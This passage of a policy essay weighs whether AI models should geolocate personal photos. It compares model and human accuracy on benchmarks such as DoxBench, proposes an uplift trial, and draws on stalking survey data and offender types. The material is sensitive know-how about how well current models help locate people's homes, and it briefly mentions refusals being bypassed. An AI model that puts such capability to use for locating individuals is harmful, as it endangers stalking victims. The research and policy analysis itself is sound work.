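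This only works if people broadly agree on what is appropriate. Yang and colleagues had annotators answer seven questions about each of 1,200 photos, such as whether the photographer meant to show the place, whether a face was visible, and whether the photo contained location clues its owner had probably overlooked. The last question was how exact an answer should be. Agreement on that question was 0.83 for 200 photos that two people judged separately, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

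That agreement is high, but some of it must come from the detailed guidelines the annotators had trained on, which set withholding as the default for politically sensitive events, unlawful behavior and children. People who had never seen the guidelines might agree less, and people in different countries might agree even less.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that studies of language models use the theory of contextual integrity without adopting its fundamental tenets, which can lead to wrong conclusions and flawed designs. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* adds that attempts to apply the theory tend to set the norms in advance, using legal codes, crowdsourced opinions or the researchers' own judgment. Laws don't always match the norms people live by, and a survey of individual preferences may miss what a community expects. Yang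 and colleagues drew on European, American and international law and their own reading of 100 images to write their guidelines.

A more serious gap is that Chen and colleagues don't account for who receives the answer, which matters a great deal in the theory. They set the fitting level of detail by what the image shows, however the user words the request, so a friend and a stalker would get the same answer. They have a good practical reason, since a stalker can lie about who he is. But their rule is cruder than the theory, and closer to withholding by default for certain kinds of picture.

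In the protest photo example that Yang and colleagues give, a model over-discloses by saying that the photo was taken at the Verkhovna Rada in Kyiv, Ukraine's parliament building, which many Ukrainians would recognize at once. A famous building favors an exact answer and a protest counts against one, and in this example the protest outweighs the building's fame. Yet a reporter checking whether the protest happened there needs the exact location. Conflicts and protests make up much of what open-source investigators try to locate, so this policy would also seriously hinder honest users like them.

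### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about quantities. Consider all requests of some particular kind, such as requests to locate photos of houses. Refusing them does more good than harm if

$$p \times u \times h > (1 - p) \times b$$

Here $p$ is the share of requests from people who would use the answer to harm someone, and the uplift $u$ is how much the answer raises such a person's chance of finding the target. The harm if the target is found is $h$, and $b$ is the benefit an honest user loses when the model refuses.

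Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in 10,000 is malicious and that an answer raises the stalker's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the harm is at least about 100,000 times the benefit to one honest user. If one request in 100 is malicious, the harm needs to be only about 1,000 times the benefit. People who favor withholding tend to think that an answer helps a stalker a lot ($u$) and that the harm ($h$) is large, while people who favor answering think that few requests are malicious ($p$) and that an answer helps a stalker little ($u$). Those who would decide image by image think the share of malicious requests ($p$) and the benefit to honest users ($b$) differ too much between a landmark and a bedroom window for one rule to suit both.

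Someone who takes contextual integrity seriously may not accept the formula, because a flow of information can break a norm even if it causes no harm. A man who finds out where a stranger lives and never goes there has still learned something she didn't share with him. But someone with this view still needs to know whether refusals would work and what else they would prevent.

**How large is the gain over an unaided non-expert?** Luo and colleagues found that models located photos precisely about twice as often as untrained people did, but they compared models alone with people alone. A randomized trial of non-experts with and without a model, using everyday photos of homes, would be more useful. A small difference at close range should reassure supporters of withholding, while a large one would mean that the whisk comparison fails for beginners. A gain that was large for homes but negligible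 for landmarks would favor deciding image by image.

**Do stalkers need help finding their victims?** If most stalkers already know where their victims live, or have an easier way to find out, a model could double a non-expert's accuracy at locating photos and still add little to stalking. Evidence of this would weaken the case for refusals, even if the test results were alarming. Case files showing that people who had moved away were found through their photos would strengthen it, and should worry even those who think the tool is nothing new. A shortage of known cases would be weaker evidence that the risk is low, because victims may never learn how they were found.

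**How much would refusals hurt honest users?** That depends on what they ask for and how exact an answer they need. If most of them want to identify landmarks or vacation spots, or would be content with the name of a city, a model could withhold the exact locations of homes without hurting them much. If investigators could keep full access through some form of vetting, the strongest objection to restriction would be much weaker. Supporters of withholding should reconsider if refusals mainly affected people documenting attacks on civilians or trying to find someone in an emergency.

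**Can models tell the cases apart?** Deciding image by image is attractive only if they can, and the results so far are discouraging. In tests by Yang and colleagues, no model's free-form answers matched the level people thought appropriate more than half the time. Chen and colleagues found some reason for hope. A simple reading of a model's internal state, taken before it answered, matched human judgment better than the answer did, so models may register more about the context than they act on. If models could tell the cases apart reliably, many people who hold the other two views would be satisfied. If they can't, those who favor deciding image by image will have to choose a default and decide which kind of mistake is worse.

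**Would other protections do more?** *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) calls refusals "inherently fragile" because people can get around them. It proposes altering photos so that models can't locate them accurately. If these alterations kept working against newer models, even committed supporters of withholding might see less need for refusals, at least for photos not yet posted. Refusals would matter more, including to people who now think them pointless, if the alterations failed or few people used them. In NPR's *Artificial intelligence can find your location in photos, worrying privacy experts* (2023), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union doubted that much could be done beyond being aware of what is in the background of the photos you post.

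## How much better models are than an untrained person

The best AI models now locate everyday photos more precisely than untrained people do. In the most relevant comparison, which used snapshots from California, two models came within 564 m of the right spot about three times as often as untrained people did. But that doesn't measure how much a model helps an untrained person, and nobody seems to have tested untrained people with a model against untrained people with only a search engine. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which photos, people and model the researchers chose.

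### Five hundred photos from California

Luo and colleagues built DoxBench to resemble the pictures people post of their own lives. They took all 500 photos themselves with iPhones, from a car and on foot, in San Francisco, San Jose, Sacramento, Los Angeles, Irvine and San Diego. They staged more than 100 scenes with people in them, including selfies, and deliberately included house numbers, license plates and distinctive exteriors. The phones recorded the true coordinates, which the researchers kept for scoring.

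Most of the photos fall into the three risk levels described earlier: a recognizable person away from home, a home with nobody recognizable, and a home with a recognizable person. Another 46 show the location mainly in a reflection, for instance in a car door.

The human baseline comes from 268 non-experts with less than six months' experience of photo geolocation. Luo and colleagues recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table gives the results for these people and for some of the 13 models, each making one guess per photo.

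| | Photos answered | Median error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro placed photos precisely 3.3 times as often as the non-experts, and GPT-5 2.9 times as often. All seven reasoning models averaged 11.6%, about twice the human rate, but that average includes models that declined to locate most of the photos. Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download and run, was barely better than the non-experts. With three guesses per photo, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each placed 22% precisely.

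Photos of private homes were harder for the models than photos of people in public. On a first guess, average precise accuracy fell by 11.1 points from the first risk level (people in public) to the second (private homes), and by another 2.8 points for homes with a recognizable person in the picture. A residential street probably has fewer shop names and other unusual details than a place where people go out. Average precise accuracy for reflections was only 3.5%. The human score of 6.0% covers all the photos together, so it isn't clear whether the models' advantage also shrinks for photos of homes, which matter most here.

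The human baseline could be too low or too high. Workers paid by the task have little reason to spend an hour on one photo, as a stalker might. Some may also have asked a chatbot, which would have raised the score of a group meant to work without one. Luo and colleagues give few details of how the workers did the task.

The models were at a disadvantage too, because at least o3 ran without the web search and zoom tools that ChatGPT users had. Luo and colleagues later gave o3 those tools for about 30 photos on which it had missed by more than 30 km or given no usable answer. The number it placed in the right neighborhood rose from one to nine. But they had picked these photos because o3 had failed on them, so it would probably have done somewhat better on a second attempt even without the tools.

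### Photos the models skipped

People answered almost every photo, while the models skipped many, sometimes because they declined to locate a private place. The "Within 564 m" column is a share of all photos, so a skip counts as a miss there, though not in every column of the table. GPT-5 was right on 17.4% of all photos, or 22% of those it answered.

The median error excludes skipped photos. GPT-4o's is only 0.4 km because it answered about one photo in eight, and those were probably easy ones. When Luo and colleagues got Claude Opus 4 to answer photos it had skipped, it placed only 3.9% of them within 564 m, compared with 30.9% of the photos it answered from the start. Skipping hard photos therefore lowers a model's median error, while the median for people includes nearly all the photos that baffled them.

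For someone who wants a location, a skip is no more useful than a miss, but it is less misleading, and he can fall back on his own guess. Suppose he does that whenever GPT-5 gives no answer, and is right as often as the average non-expert. His total would be

$$17.4\% + 21.6\% \times 6.0\% \approx 18.7\%$$

That is only slightly better than GPT-5 alone, and it may be an overestimate if the skipped photos are hard for people too. He could gain more by using a different model.

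### Measuring the gap in bits

Luo and colleagues combine answering and accuracy in a single score, which they call GLARE (Geolocation Leakage and Risk Estimate). It estimates how much an answer narrows the search for the true location, in bits. One bit of information halves the area left to search, two bits cut it to a quarter, and so on. The formula is

$$\text{GLARE} = H + v \log_2\!\left(\frac{A_0}{\pi\, d_{50}\, \bar{d}}\right)$$

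$$H = -v\log_2 v - (1-v)\log_2(1-v)$$

Here $v$ is the share of photos answered, $d_{50}$ is the median error and $\bar{d}$ is the mean error, both in kilometers. $A_0$ is the earth's land area, 148 million km². The denominator $\pi d_{50}\bar{d}$ is the area of a circle whose radius is the geometric mean of the median and mean errors, so the logarithm is the number of times the earth's land area must be halved to equal the area of that circle. $H$ adds a small amount for the information contained in whether the model answers at all.

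GPT-5 answered 78.4% of the photos, with a median error of 4.35 km and a mean of 11.26 km. Its circle covers about 154 km², and getting down to that from all the land on earth takes 19.88 halvings:

$$0.75 + 0.784 \times 19.88 \approx 16.3 \text{ bits}$$

The non-experts had a median error of 37.22 km and a mean of 140.08 km, which gives a circle of about 16,400 km²:

$$0.07 + 0.991 \times 13.14 \approx 13.1 \text{ bits}$$

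Luo and colleagues multiply all scores by 100 to make them easier to compare, so the published figures are 1,634 and 1,310. Reading these as literal bits would greatly exaggerate how much anyone learned, since locating a photo to within one square kilometer anywhere on earth takes only about 27 bits.

The gap of 3.2 bits means a search area about nine times smaller. On the photos GPT-5 answered, its circle is more than 100 times smaller than the human one, but counting the photos it skipped cuts that advantage, measured in bits, by about half.

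GLARE is a reasonable way to penalize a model that rarely answers, but the exact score doesn't mean much. The $H$ term is largest when a model answers exactly half the photos, which is an odd thing to reward. Luo and colleagues derive it as an upper limit on what someone could learn from whether the model answers, then add that full limit to the score. They also removed outliers from the models' errors, which lowers the mean error and raises the score, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they did the same for people.

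The starting area matters even more. California has about 404,000 km² of land, so learning that a photo comes from there is worth about 8.5 bits to someone who starts with the whole world, but nothing to a stalker who already knows his target lives in the state. Starting from California, GPT-5 scores about 9.7 bits and the non-experts about 4.7. The gap grows from 3.2 bits to 5 with the same guesses, because a skipped photo lowers the score less when there is less to learn from an answer. For someone who already knows the state, GPT-5's lead over an untrained person is larger than in the published scores.

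### Other tests with untrained people

Two other tests compared models with untrained people, using Google Street View rather than snapshots. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,602 images from 88 countries. Its human baseline came from eight volunteers, including the authors, with little or no GeoGuessr experience. The best model was OpenAI's o1, a predecessor of o3.

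In *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), both models and people could turn around and move along the street before guessing. The test used 1,200 locations in 100 cities, from New York to Inuvik in northern Canada. Six student volunteers, from beginners to intermediate GeoGuessr players, completed 380 rounds. The volunteers named the right city 7.1% of the time, compared with 50.1% for Gemini 3 Flash.

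| Test | Images | Median error, people | Median error, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | California snapshots | 37 km | 4.4 km (GPT-5) |
| Jay and colleagues | Single street views, worldwide | 3,737 km | 183 km (o1) |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Explorable street views, 100 cities | 996 km | 5 km (Gemini 3 Flash) |

The human medians differ by a factor of 100, surely at least partly because the Mechanical Turk workers had an easier task than the volunteers. All the workers' photos came from six metropolitan areas in one state. Many of the workers probably live in the United States, and anyone who recognizes a photo as Los Angeles is already within a few dozen kilometers. The workers could also look things up. Being allowed to look around helped as well. When the volunteers in the test by Jay and colleagues saw the full scene around the camera, on a smaller set of places, their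 median error fell to 2,078 km.

Untrained people vary in skill. Even among the six students, average errors ranged from 1,720 km to 3,751 km, and Mukherjee and colleagues advise treating their human results only as a reference point. A former partner who knows the victim's city, and perhaps her taste in neighborhoods, would start well ahead of all these people.

Someone who picks a weak model may gain very little. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, had a median error of 688 km when it could explore. When it was given four fixed views of each place instead, the error rose to 1,115 km, which was worse than the students' result.

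Neither Street View test gives the share of human guesses within 1 km, which would matter more than the medians to someone looking for a house.

Jay and colleagues compared the errors of people and GPT-4o image by image and found a correlation of only 0.196, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. If people and models tend to fail on different photos, a person working with a model might do better than either alone, but only if the person knows when to overrule the model.

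### Different photos, different answers

The choice of photos can matter as much as the choice of model. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four existing photo collections. GPT-4.1, the best overall, placed 61% of photos within 1 km in a collection meant to resemble social media posts, but only 23% and 19% in two collections from Flickr. It placed only 11.6% of street views from around the world within 100 km. The same model placed 13.8% of the DoxBench photos within 564 m.

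About 85% of the photos in the social media collection contain text, such as a shop sign. Whether 61% is realistic depends on how many of a victim's photos do too. Someone who posts mostly from restaurants and vacation spots is probably easier to locate there than at home.

Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor photos without landmarks or other giveaways from five sources, including DoxBench and photos they took themselves. Gemini 3 Flash still placed 25.7% of them within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km. GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% within 1 km and 48.4% within 25 km.

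Those results come from a procedure the researchers designed to get the most out of the models. When they just asked GPT-5-mini where each photo was taken, it placed 7.6% of the photos within 1 km of the correct location, or 11.1% with web search. An untrained person is likely to just ask, so these lower figures better reflect what they would get from that model. The difference may not last, because anyone can build a good procedure into an app that takes no skill to use. Shi and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, so their results can't show how much better even the full procedure is than an untrained person.

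The reported cost per photo was about 17 cents for Gemini 3 Flash and 12 cents for GPT-5-mini. For both models, that is less than 70 cents for each photo placed within 1 km. Someone who ran 100 similar photos through Gemini 3 Flash would spend about $17 and get roughly 26 locations accurate to within 1 km, but wouldn't know which ones were accurate.

Anthropic ran the largest recent test, published in September 2026. It gave models 6,000 photos from Flickr and no tools, not even web search.

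| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |

Models may have seen some of these public photos in training, but Anthropic reports similar results on photos from after the models' training data ended.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came within 1 km 16.7% of the time, 1.7 times as often as Claude Sonnet 5, although their median errors were almost identical. Models with similar medians can therefore differ in how often they locate a photo precisely, which matters most to someone in hiding. Kimi K3's result also suggests that open models have improved a lot since Llama 4 Maverick barely beat the Mechanical Turk workers, though the two tests used different photos and distance thresholds.

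Anthropic had no human results for its photos, so it used results from the game GeoGuessr. Players, who could pan around Street View scenes, had a median error of 1,714 km in the Gold Division and 151 km in the top Champion Division. The comparison is decent evidence that the best models can beat experts at finding roughly the right area, but it gives little idea of how often an ordinary person would find the right street. No test of this size seems to exist yet for GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

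All these tests also leave out the words that people post with their pictures. In *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), Wang, Shao and Kim tested models on Korean street views with and without captions. Captions that revealed details about the location raised accuracy substantially, and the type of input mattered more than the model's size or design. In this respect, the photo-only tests probably understate what someone can learn from a real account. They don't necessarily understate uplift, because a revealing caption also helps a person who has only a search engine.

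### Models against reverse image search

An untrained person without a chatbot can still put a photo into Google Lens, a free reverse image search tool. Bellingcat included Lens as a control in two trials in 2025, which are the closest thing available to a comparison between AI models and ordinary tools.

In June, Bellingcat tested 20 models and Lens on 25 of its staff's vacation photos, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. The photos came from every continent, and only some had recognizable features. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, and Lens beat most of the models. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reported that a few ChatGPT models did better than Lens, but not by much. Press reports that spring had called the same family of models scary, and The Map Room attributed the difference in tone largely to Bellingcat's comparing them with an existing tool.

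Two months later Bellingcat repeated the trial with 24 models and the 20 photos it had not published. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just withdrawn. The older model had named the right street in one picture of a city street with skyscrapers, while GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. The €200-a-month Pro version, tested on five of the hardest photos, was no more accurate than o4-mini-high. A company can release a newer model that is worse at this task without meaning to.

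Google AI Mode, a version of Google's search engine that answers using its Gemini model, came first in the second trial. The comparison is now harder to interpret because someone who had never opened a chatbot might have used AI Mode without thinking of it as AI.

These trials suggest that in mid-2025 the best models added only a little to what Lens could already do. But the trials were small, and a score of 10 required only a specific place such as a neighborhood, a trail or a landmark. Vacation photos also suit Lens because tourists photograph the same places, while there may be no other picture of a particular back yard online. The models could have a larger advantage on photos of homes. Their general accuracy has also improved since then.

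Combining a model with image search doesn't always help. When Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top ten results from Lens, its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km, apparently because many of the results were irrelevant. Their table also shows the share of correct countries falling from 80% to under 4%. That is hard to reconcile with a median error of 368 km, so they may have recorded the answers incorrectly.

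### From a hit to a front door

A guess that counts as precise in these tests can still leave a lot of searching. A circle with a radius of 564 m has an area of

$$\pi \times 0.564^2 \approx 1.0 \text{ km}^2$$

In a fairly ordinary suburb with 1,000 homes per square kilometer, a guess that only just qualifies as precise leaves 1,000 possible homes. With the 1 km threshold that most researchers use, it leaves about 3,100. Either number could be ten times higher in the center of a large city. On a country road with five homes per square kilometer, the guess that leaves 1,000 homes in the suburb leaves only five, so an imprecise answer gives less protection to people who move somewhere remote to get away from someone.

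Many guesses within the 564 m threshold are much closer than that. Luo and colleagues also checked how often a guess landed in the right census block, the smallest area the US Census Bureau uses, which in a city is often a single block. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess did so for 32 photos, roughly one in sixteen, and o3's for 34. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is about a third of the number it placed within 564 m. Even a guess in the right block may not identify the house.

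How much the remaining distance protects someone depends on what the photo shows. A stalker can recognize a house from a photo of its front, but a photo of a kitchen may give him no way to choose among 1,000 homes. Some people would be in danger before anyone found their door, because a stalker who knows the right few streets can wait at the nearest bus stop.

Models aren't yet much help with this last step. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, showed five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, street photos from 30 cities and asked whether each had been taken within 150 m of a named place. At the density assumed above, a circle that size holds about 70 homes. They scored the answers with a standard measure of how well someone tells true claims from false ones:

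$$d' = z(\text{share of true claims accepted}) - z(\text{share of false claims accepted})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, which keeps a model from scoring well just by saying yes to everything. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. A $d'$ of 1 is still weak, since a model with no bias toward yes or no would be right only about 69% of the time. None of the five models reached 1 at that distance. When they wrongly accepted a claim, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 84% of the time. Someone who asked a model to confirm that he had found the right street would often get a confident but unreliable answer.

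### The trial nobody has run

On DoxBench, GPT-5 scored 11 percentage points higher than the Mechanical Turk workers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14 points higher. Treating these differences as uplift, the improvement a model gives an untrained person, requires two unsafe assumptions: that a person with a model simply accepts its first answer, and that the workers did as well as an untrained person can with ordinary tools.

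People using these models ask follow-up questions, add what they already know, and try again. This could help a good deal, but in a second experiment Zhang and Wang found that it can also backfire. They told models that the photographer had been near a named place, which was true but could be several kilometers off. The models gave that place as their answer almost as often when it was far away as when it was close. When the image offered few clues, the typical error equaled the distance to the named place, so the model had added nothing to what the user had told it. A former partner who mentions the part of town he suspects might just get his own guess back. One of the five models was measurably less accurate with a true hint than with none.

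The second assumption probably makes the uplift look too large. A determined person who spent an evening with maps and reverse image search would presumably do better than a worker who was paid to answer and move on. But he could also spend that evening using the model, and the existing tests can't show how much that would help him.

No published trial seems to have compared how well two groups of novices locate photos, one using a model and the other using ordinary search. Such a trial wouldn't be especially hard to run. Researchers would randomly assign people with little experience of photo geolocation to the two groups. One group would get web search, online maps and reverse image search, and the other would get the same tools plus a current model with its own search and zoom features. The researchers would have to either switch off the search engines' AI answers for the first group or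 state that they counted them as part of ordinary search.

The photos should be new, so that they aren't already in the models' training data or the search engines' indexes. Most should show the homes and streets of volunteers who have agreed to let strangers look for them, with some pictures of public places for comparison. Some participants should get several photos from one volunteer. Some should also be told the city, as a former partner might know it. Paying participants for correct answers and allowing them an hour or more per volunteer would bring their effort closer to that of someone who really wants to know where a person lives.

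The main results would be the share of attempts that end within 564 m and the share that find the right building. The researchers should count every attempt in the group they assigned the person to, even if the model refused, because users of that model would face refusals too. They should time each attempt, since a model might save hours without making anyone more accurate. They should also ask participants how sure they are, to see how often people believe a wrong answer. Running the model alone on the same photos would show whether people made its answers better or worse.

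The number of attempts needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

attempts, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates in the two groups. If ordinary search gets 6% of photos within 564 m, as the non-experts did on DoxBench, and the model doubles that to 12%, about 350 attempts per group would be enough. If it raises the rate only to 8%, the trial would need about 2,500. Several attempts by the same person, or at the same home, are not fully independent, so the real numbers would have to be somewhat higher. The smaller trial is well within the means of a university department, and it could settle whether a model doubles a novice's chances.

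## Whether location is what stalkers and doxers lack

Doubling a novice's chance of locating a photo helps him only if he doesn't already know where to find the person who took it. Most stalkers know their victims, often as a current or former partner, and many can find them without photos. The people it would help most are former partners of women who have moved away, strangers fixated on someone they follow online, and harassers of anonymous accounts. They are a minority of offenders, but stalking is so common that they can still have several hundred thousand victims a year in the United States.

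### Most victims know their stalker

About 105,000 people aged 16 or older answered the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' latest stalking survey, in 2019, and the Justice Department's Office on Violence Against Women (2022) reported the results to Congress. The survey counted someone as a victim if, in the past year, another person had repeatedly followed, contacted or otherwise intruded on them in a way that caused fear or substantial emotional distress, or would have frightened a reasonable person. By that definition, 1.3% of the population, or 3.4 million people, had been stalked. About 67% of them knew the offender, 18% said the offender was a stranger, and 14% couldn't tell what the relationship was.

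Former partners were responsible in 19% of cases, current partners in 6%, and acquaintances in 38%. Acquaintances here include friends, neighbors, housemates, coworkers and classmates.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a separate telephone survey, which produces much higher rates. Smith, Basile and Kresnow (2022), in *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, found that 6.9% of women and 4.1% of men had experienced stalking in the year before they answered in 2016 or 2017, and that 31.2% of women and 16.1% of men had experienced it at some point in their lives. The survey counted repeated unwanted behavior by one person as stalking if it left the victim afraid or worried about someone's safety, or came with a threat of physical harm. The response rate was only 7.6%, and people who had experienced stalking may have been more willing to complete the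 survey.

CDC questioned another 15,609 adults between September 2023 and September 2024. The lifetime stalking figures were 22.5% for women and 9.7% for men, according to CDC's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025). The share of women who have ever been stalked can hardly have fallen by more than a quarter in seven years, so the questions or the sample probably changed. The totals are therefore uncertain, but the findings about who the offenders are are more consistent across surveys.

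Academic research supports this. *State of the Art of Stalking* (Spitzberg and Cupach, 2007) combined 175 studies and found that 70% of victims knew their stalker and that half of all stalking grew out of a romantic relationship. *Study of Stalkers* (Mullen et al., 1999) described 145 stalkers whom courts, police, doctors and others had referred to a forensic psychiatry clinic in Victoria, Australia.

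| Source | Sample | What counted as stalking | Current or former partner | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office on Violence Against Women | About 105,000 US residents aged 16 or older, 2019 | Repeated unwanted behavior in the past year, with actual or reasonable fear, or serious distress | 25% | 18% |
| Smith and colleagues | 27,571 US adults, 2016–17 | Repeated unwanted behavior by one person at any time in life, with fear or a threat of physical harm | 43% of female victims, 32% of male victims | 19% of female victims, 20% of male victims |
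| Spitzberg and Cupach | 175 studies | Varies by study | About half | Up to 30% |
| Mullen and colleagues | 145 stalkers at a clinic, 1993–97 | At least 10 unwelcome approaches or messages over at least four weeks | 30% (former partners only) | 14% |

Mullen and colleagues warn that their clinic saw the more severe cases and the more obvious mental disorders. Their sample also predates social media, and only two of the 145 stalkers bombarded their victims with email, so the study is little help in understanding people who become fixated on someone through photos posted online.

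A stalker who knows his victim may also not know where she is. A former husband usually knows her address, while a coworker may know only where she works. In the 2019 survey, 42% of the people who had experienced in-person stalking, about 955,000 people or 28% of all victims, said the offender had harassed their friends or family for information about their whereabouts. Some of those offenders probably wanted to know where the victim was at the time rather than where she lived, but they clearly lacked some information about her location and tried to get it. Still, many offenders knew at least one place to look, since 49% of the same group said the offender turned up at places where he had no business being, and 31% said he waited for them at home, at school or somewhere else.

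Researchers sometimes cite these surveys for more than they show. Shi and colleagues support their argument that breaches of location privacy do real harm with the estimate that 2.7 million Americans experienced stalking with technology in 2019. But most of that total has little to do with location. Two-thirds received unwanted calls, voicemails or texts, and 55% received unwanted emails or other online messages. About 14%, or 394,000 people, said the offender had tracked them with an electronic device or an app. The survey asked about 12 kinds of behavior, and working out where a photo was taken was not among them. The closest was monitoring someone's activities through social media, which 32%, or 874,000 people, reported. Their stalkers were already looking at what they posted and may now be able to learn more from it.

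### How offenders find people without a photo

Abusive partners rarely need much technical skill. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) draws on focus groups with 39 women who had sought help at New York City's Family Justice Centers and interviews with 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. It describes 27 kinds of attack, many of them very simple. Participants described 20 cases in which the abuser had bought the victim's phone or other device, and 27 participants described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared family phone plan. One woman said the phone company wouldn't let her change the name on her own number because the account was her husband's.

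Freed and colleagues call this sort of offender a "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface). He logs in like any other user and does harm with the ordinary menus and buttons. Other offenders install spyware that someone else wrote, or repurpose legitimate apps such as parental controls and Find My Friends.

Men like this stand to gain most from a tool that needs no skill, because they rely on what they can see on an ordinary screen and are stuck when that isn't enough. Locating a photo of an unremarkable street used to require a GeoGuessr champion's knowledge or a Bellingcat investigator's patience, which most of them lacked, but now they can do it by asking a chatbot.

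But many of the same men have better ways to locate someone than a photo. A shared account may show where a phone is now, while a photo shows at best where someone was when she took it. Smith and colleagues found that 16.7% of female victims and 20.5% of male victims had been tracked by GPS at some point. A tracker usually requires access to the victim's phone, account or car, all of which a partner has.

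That access can end. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape, and life apart. An abuser who lives with his victim and holds her phone gains essentially nothing from photo geolocation. It becomes useful to him during life apart, once she has a new phone, new passwords and perhaps a new address. Even then he may have other ways to find her. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which an abuser had given a device to a child he had with the victim, and a child can carry a phone to a new home without knowing that it reveals where they live.

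An offender without such access could pay for help, but few of the stalkers at the Australian clinic seem to have done so. Three hired detective agencies, three talked acquaintances into helping, one got a private investigator's license, and one hired a helicopter, which makes at most eight of the 145. Perhaps the rest had no trouble finding their victims, or perhaps some did but wouldn't spend the money or involve other people. A chatbot would make no difference to offenders who had no trouble, but it could make a large difference to the others, because it costs very little and they wouldn't have to explain themselves to a detective or a friend.

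### Which stalkers lack an address

Mullen and colleagues sorted the stalkers they studied into five types by motive and circumstances, and clinicians still use the scheme. Stalking Risk Profile's *Types of Stalking* describes the usual victim of each type. The last column of the table is inferred from those descriptions, since nobody has measured how much each type would gain.

| Type | Number at the clinic | Usual victim | What a photo's location might add |
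|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 52 | Former partner, sometimes a relative or close friend | Little, unless the victim has moved |
| Intimacy-seeking | 49 | Stranger or acquaintance he believes he loves | Potentially a lot, if he knows her only from a distance |
| Incompetent | 22 | Stranger or acquaintance he wants to date | Perhaps enough to stop him from losing interest |
| Resentful | 16 | Someone he blames for an injustice, or a stand-in | Little if he knows her workplace |
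| Predatory | 6 | Usually a female stranger | Little if he first saw her in person |

Incompetent stalkers are easy to overlook because they usually give up on a victim fairly soon. Some presumably stop because continuing is too much trouble, and a tool that finds a likely neighborhood in minutes removes some of it. Intimacy-seeking stalkers tend to persist, and Mullen and colleagues found that court orders and even prison did little to deter them. If such a man has never met the woman, he may well need her location, though he may not need a faster way to find it.

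**Former partners of people who have moved.** According to the *General Stalking Infographic* (2022) from a US stalking awareness center, about one in seven stalking victims relocate. Former partners stalked about 650,000 people in 2019. If one in seven of those victims moved, then roughly

$$650{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 93{,}000$$

people a year would be living somewhere that a former partner might not know about. This is a very rough estimate. The one-in-seven figure appears to come from an older federal survey that used a different definition, and people fleeing a former partner may move more often than other victims. Some of the offenders will also learn the new address from children, mutual friends or court papers.

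Even if the group is small, the danger to each person in it is high. Former partners are far more likely to be violent than other stalkers, according to Stalking Risk Profile, and at the Australian clinic the rejected and predatory types committed more of the assaults. Stalking also lasts 22 months on average, according to Spitzberg and Cupach, which is long enough for a victim to post many photos.

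A man who asks a chatbot where a photo was taken can also look for his former wife without alerting her, an advantage that accuracy tests don't capture. If he asks her sister where she has gone, the sister can refuse, lie, or warn her, and once she knows he is looking, she can take precautions. The model may therefore add secrecy even where it adds no information that he couldn't have got some other way.

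In the 2019 survey, strangers stalked about 620,000 people, but not all of those offenders lacked the victim's location. In about 205,000 cases the stalking was entirely in person, so the offender had already found the victim at least once. In another 198,000 the offender used both in-person methods and technology. Strangers stalked the remaining 216,000 or so only through calls, messages and other technology. Many of those strangers may never have wanted to approach the victim in person, but a location could make a visit possible for any who did. About 290,000 more victims of technology-only stalking couldn't tell what their relationship to the offender was, and an unknown share of those offenders will have been strangers too.

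Public figures have this problem more than most, since thousands of strangers may feel they know them. Three of the stalkers at the Australian clinic had fixed on celebrities. Today many more people are famous to a few thousand followers but have no security staff, and many of them post or stream from home. Someone who plays video games on camera for hours a day may broadcast the same room, window and street noises every time. Her viewers know her face and schedule but not where the room is.

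### The Matsuoka case

Ena Matsuoka was in much the same position in 2019. According to news reports of a fan's arrest, he worked out which railway station was reflected in her eyes in a selfie, waited there for her, followed her home and attacked her.

He already knew who she was and what she looked like, and needed only a place to find her. The photo gave him a station, and he found her address by waiting there until he recognized her and then following her. A model that can name only the nearest station would be a modest success in a geolocation test, but it can be enough for a stalker who already knows what his target looks like.

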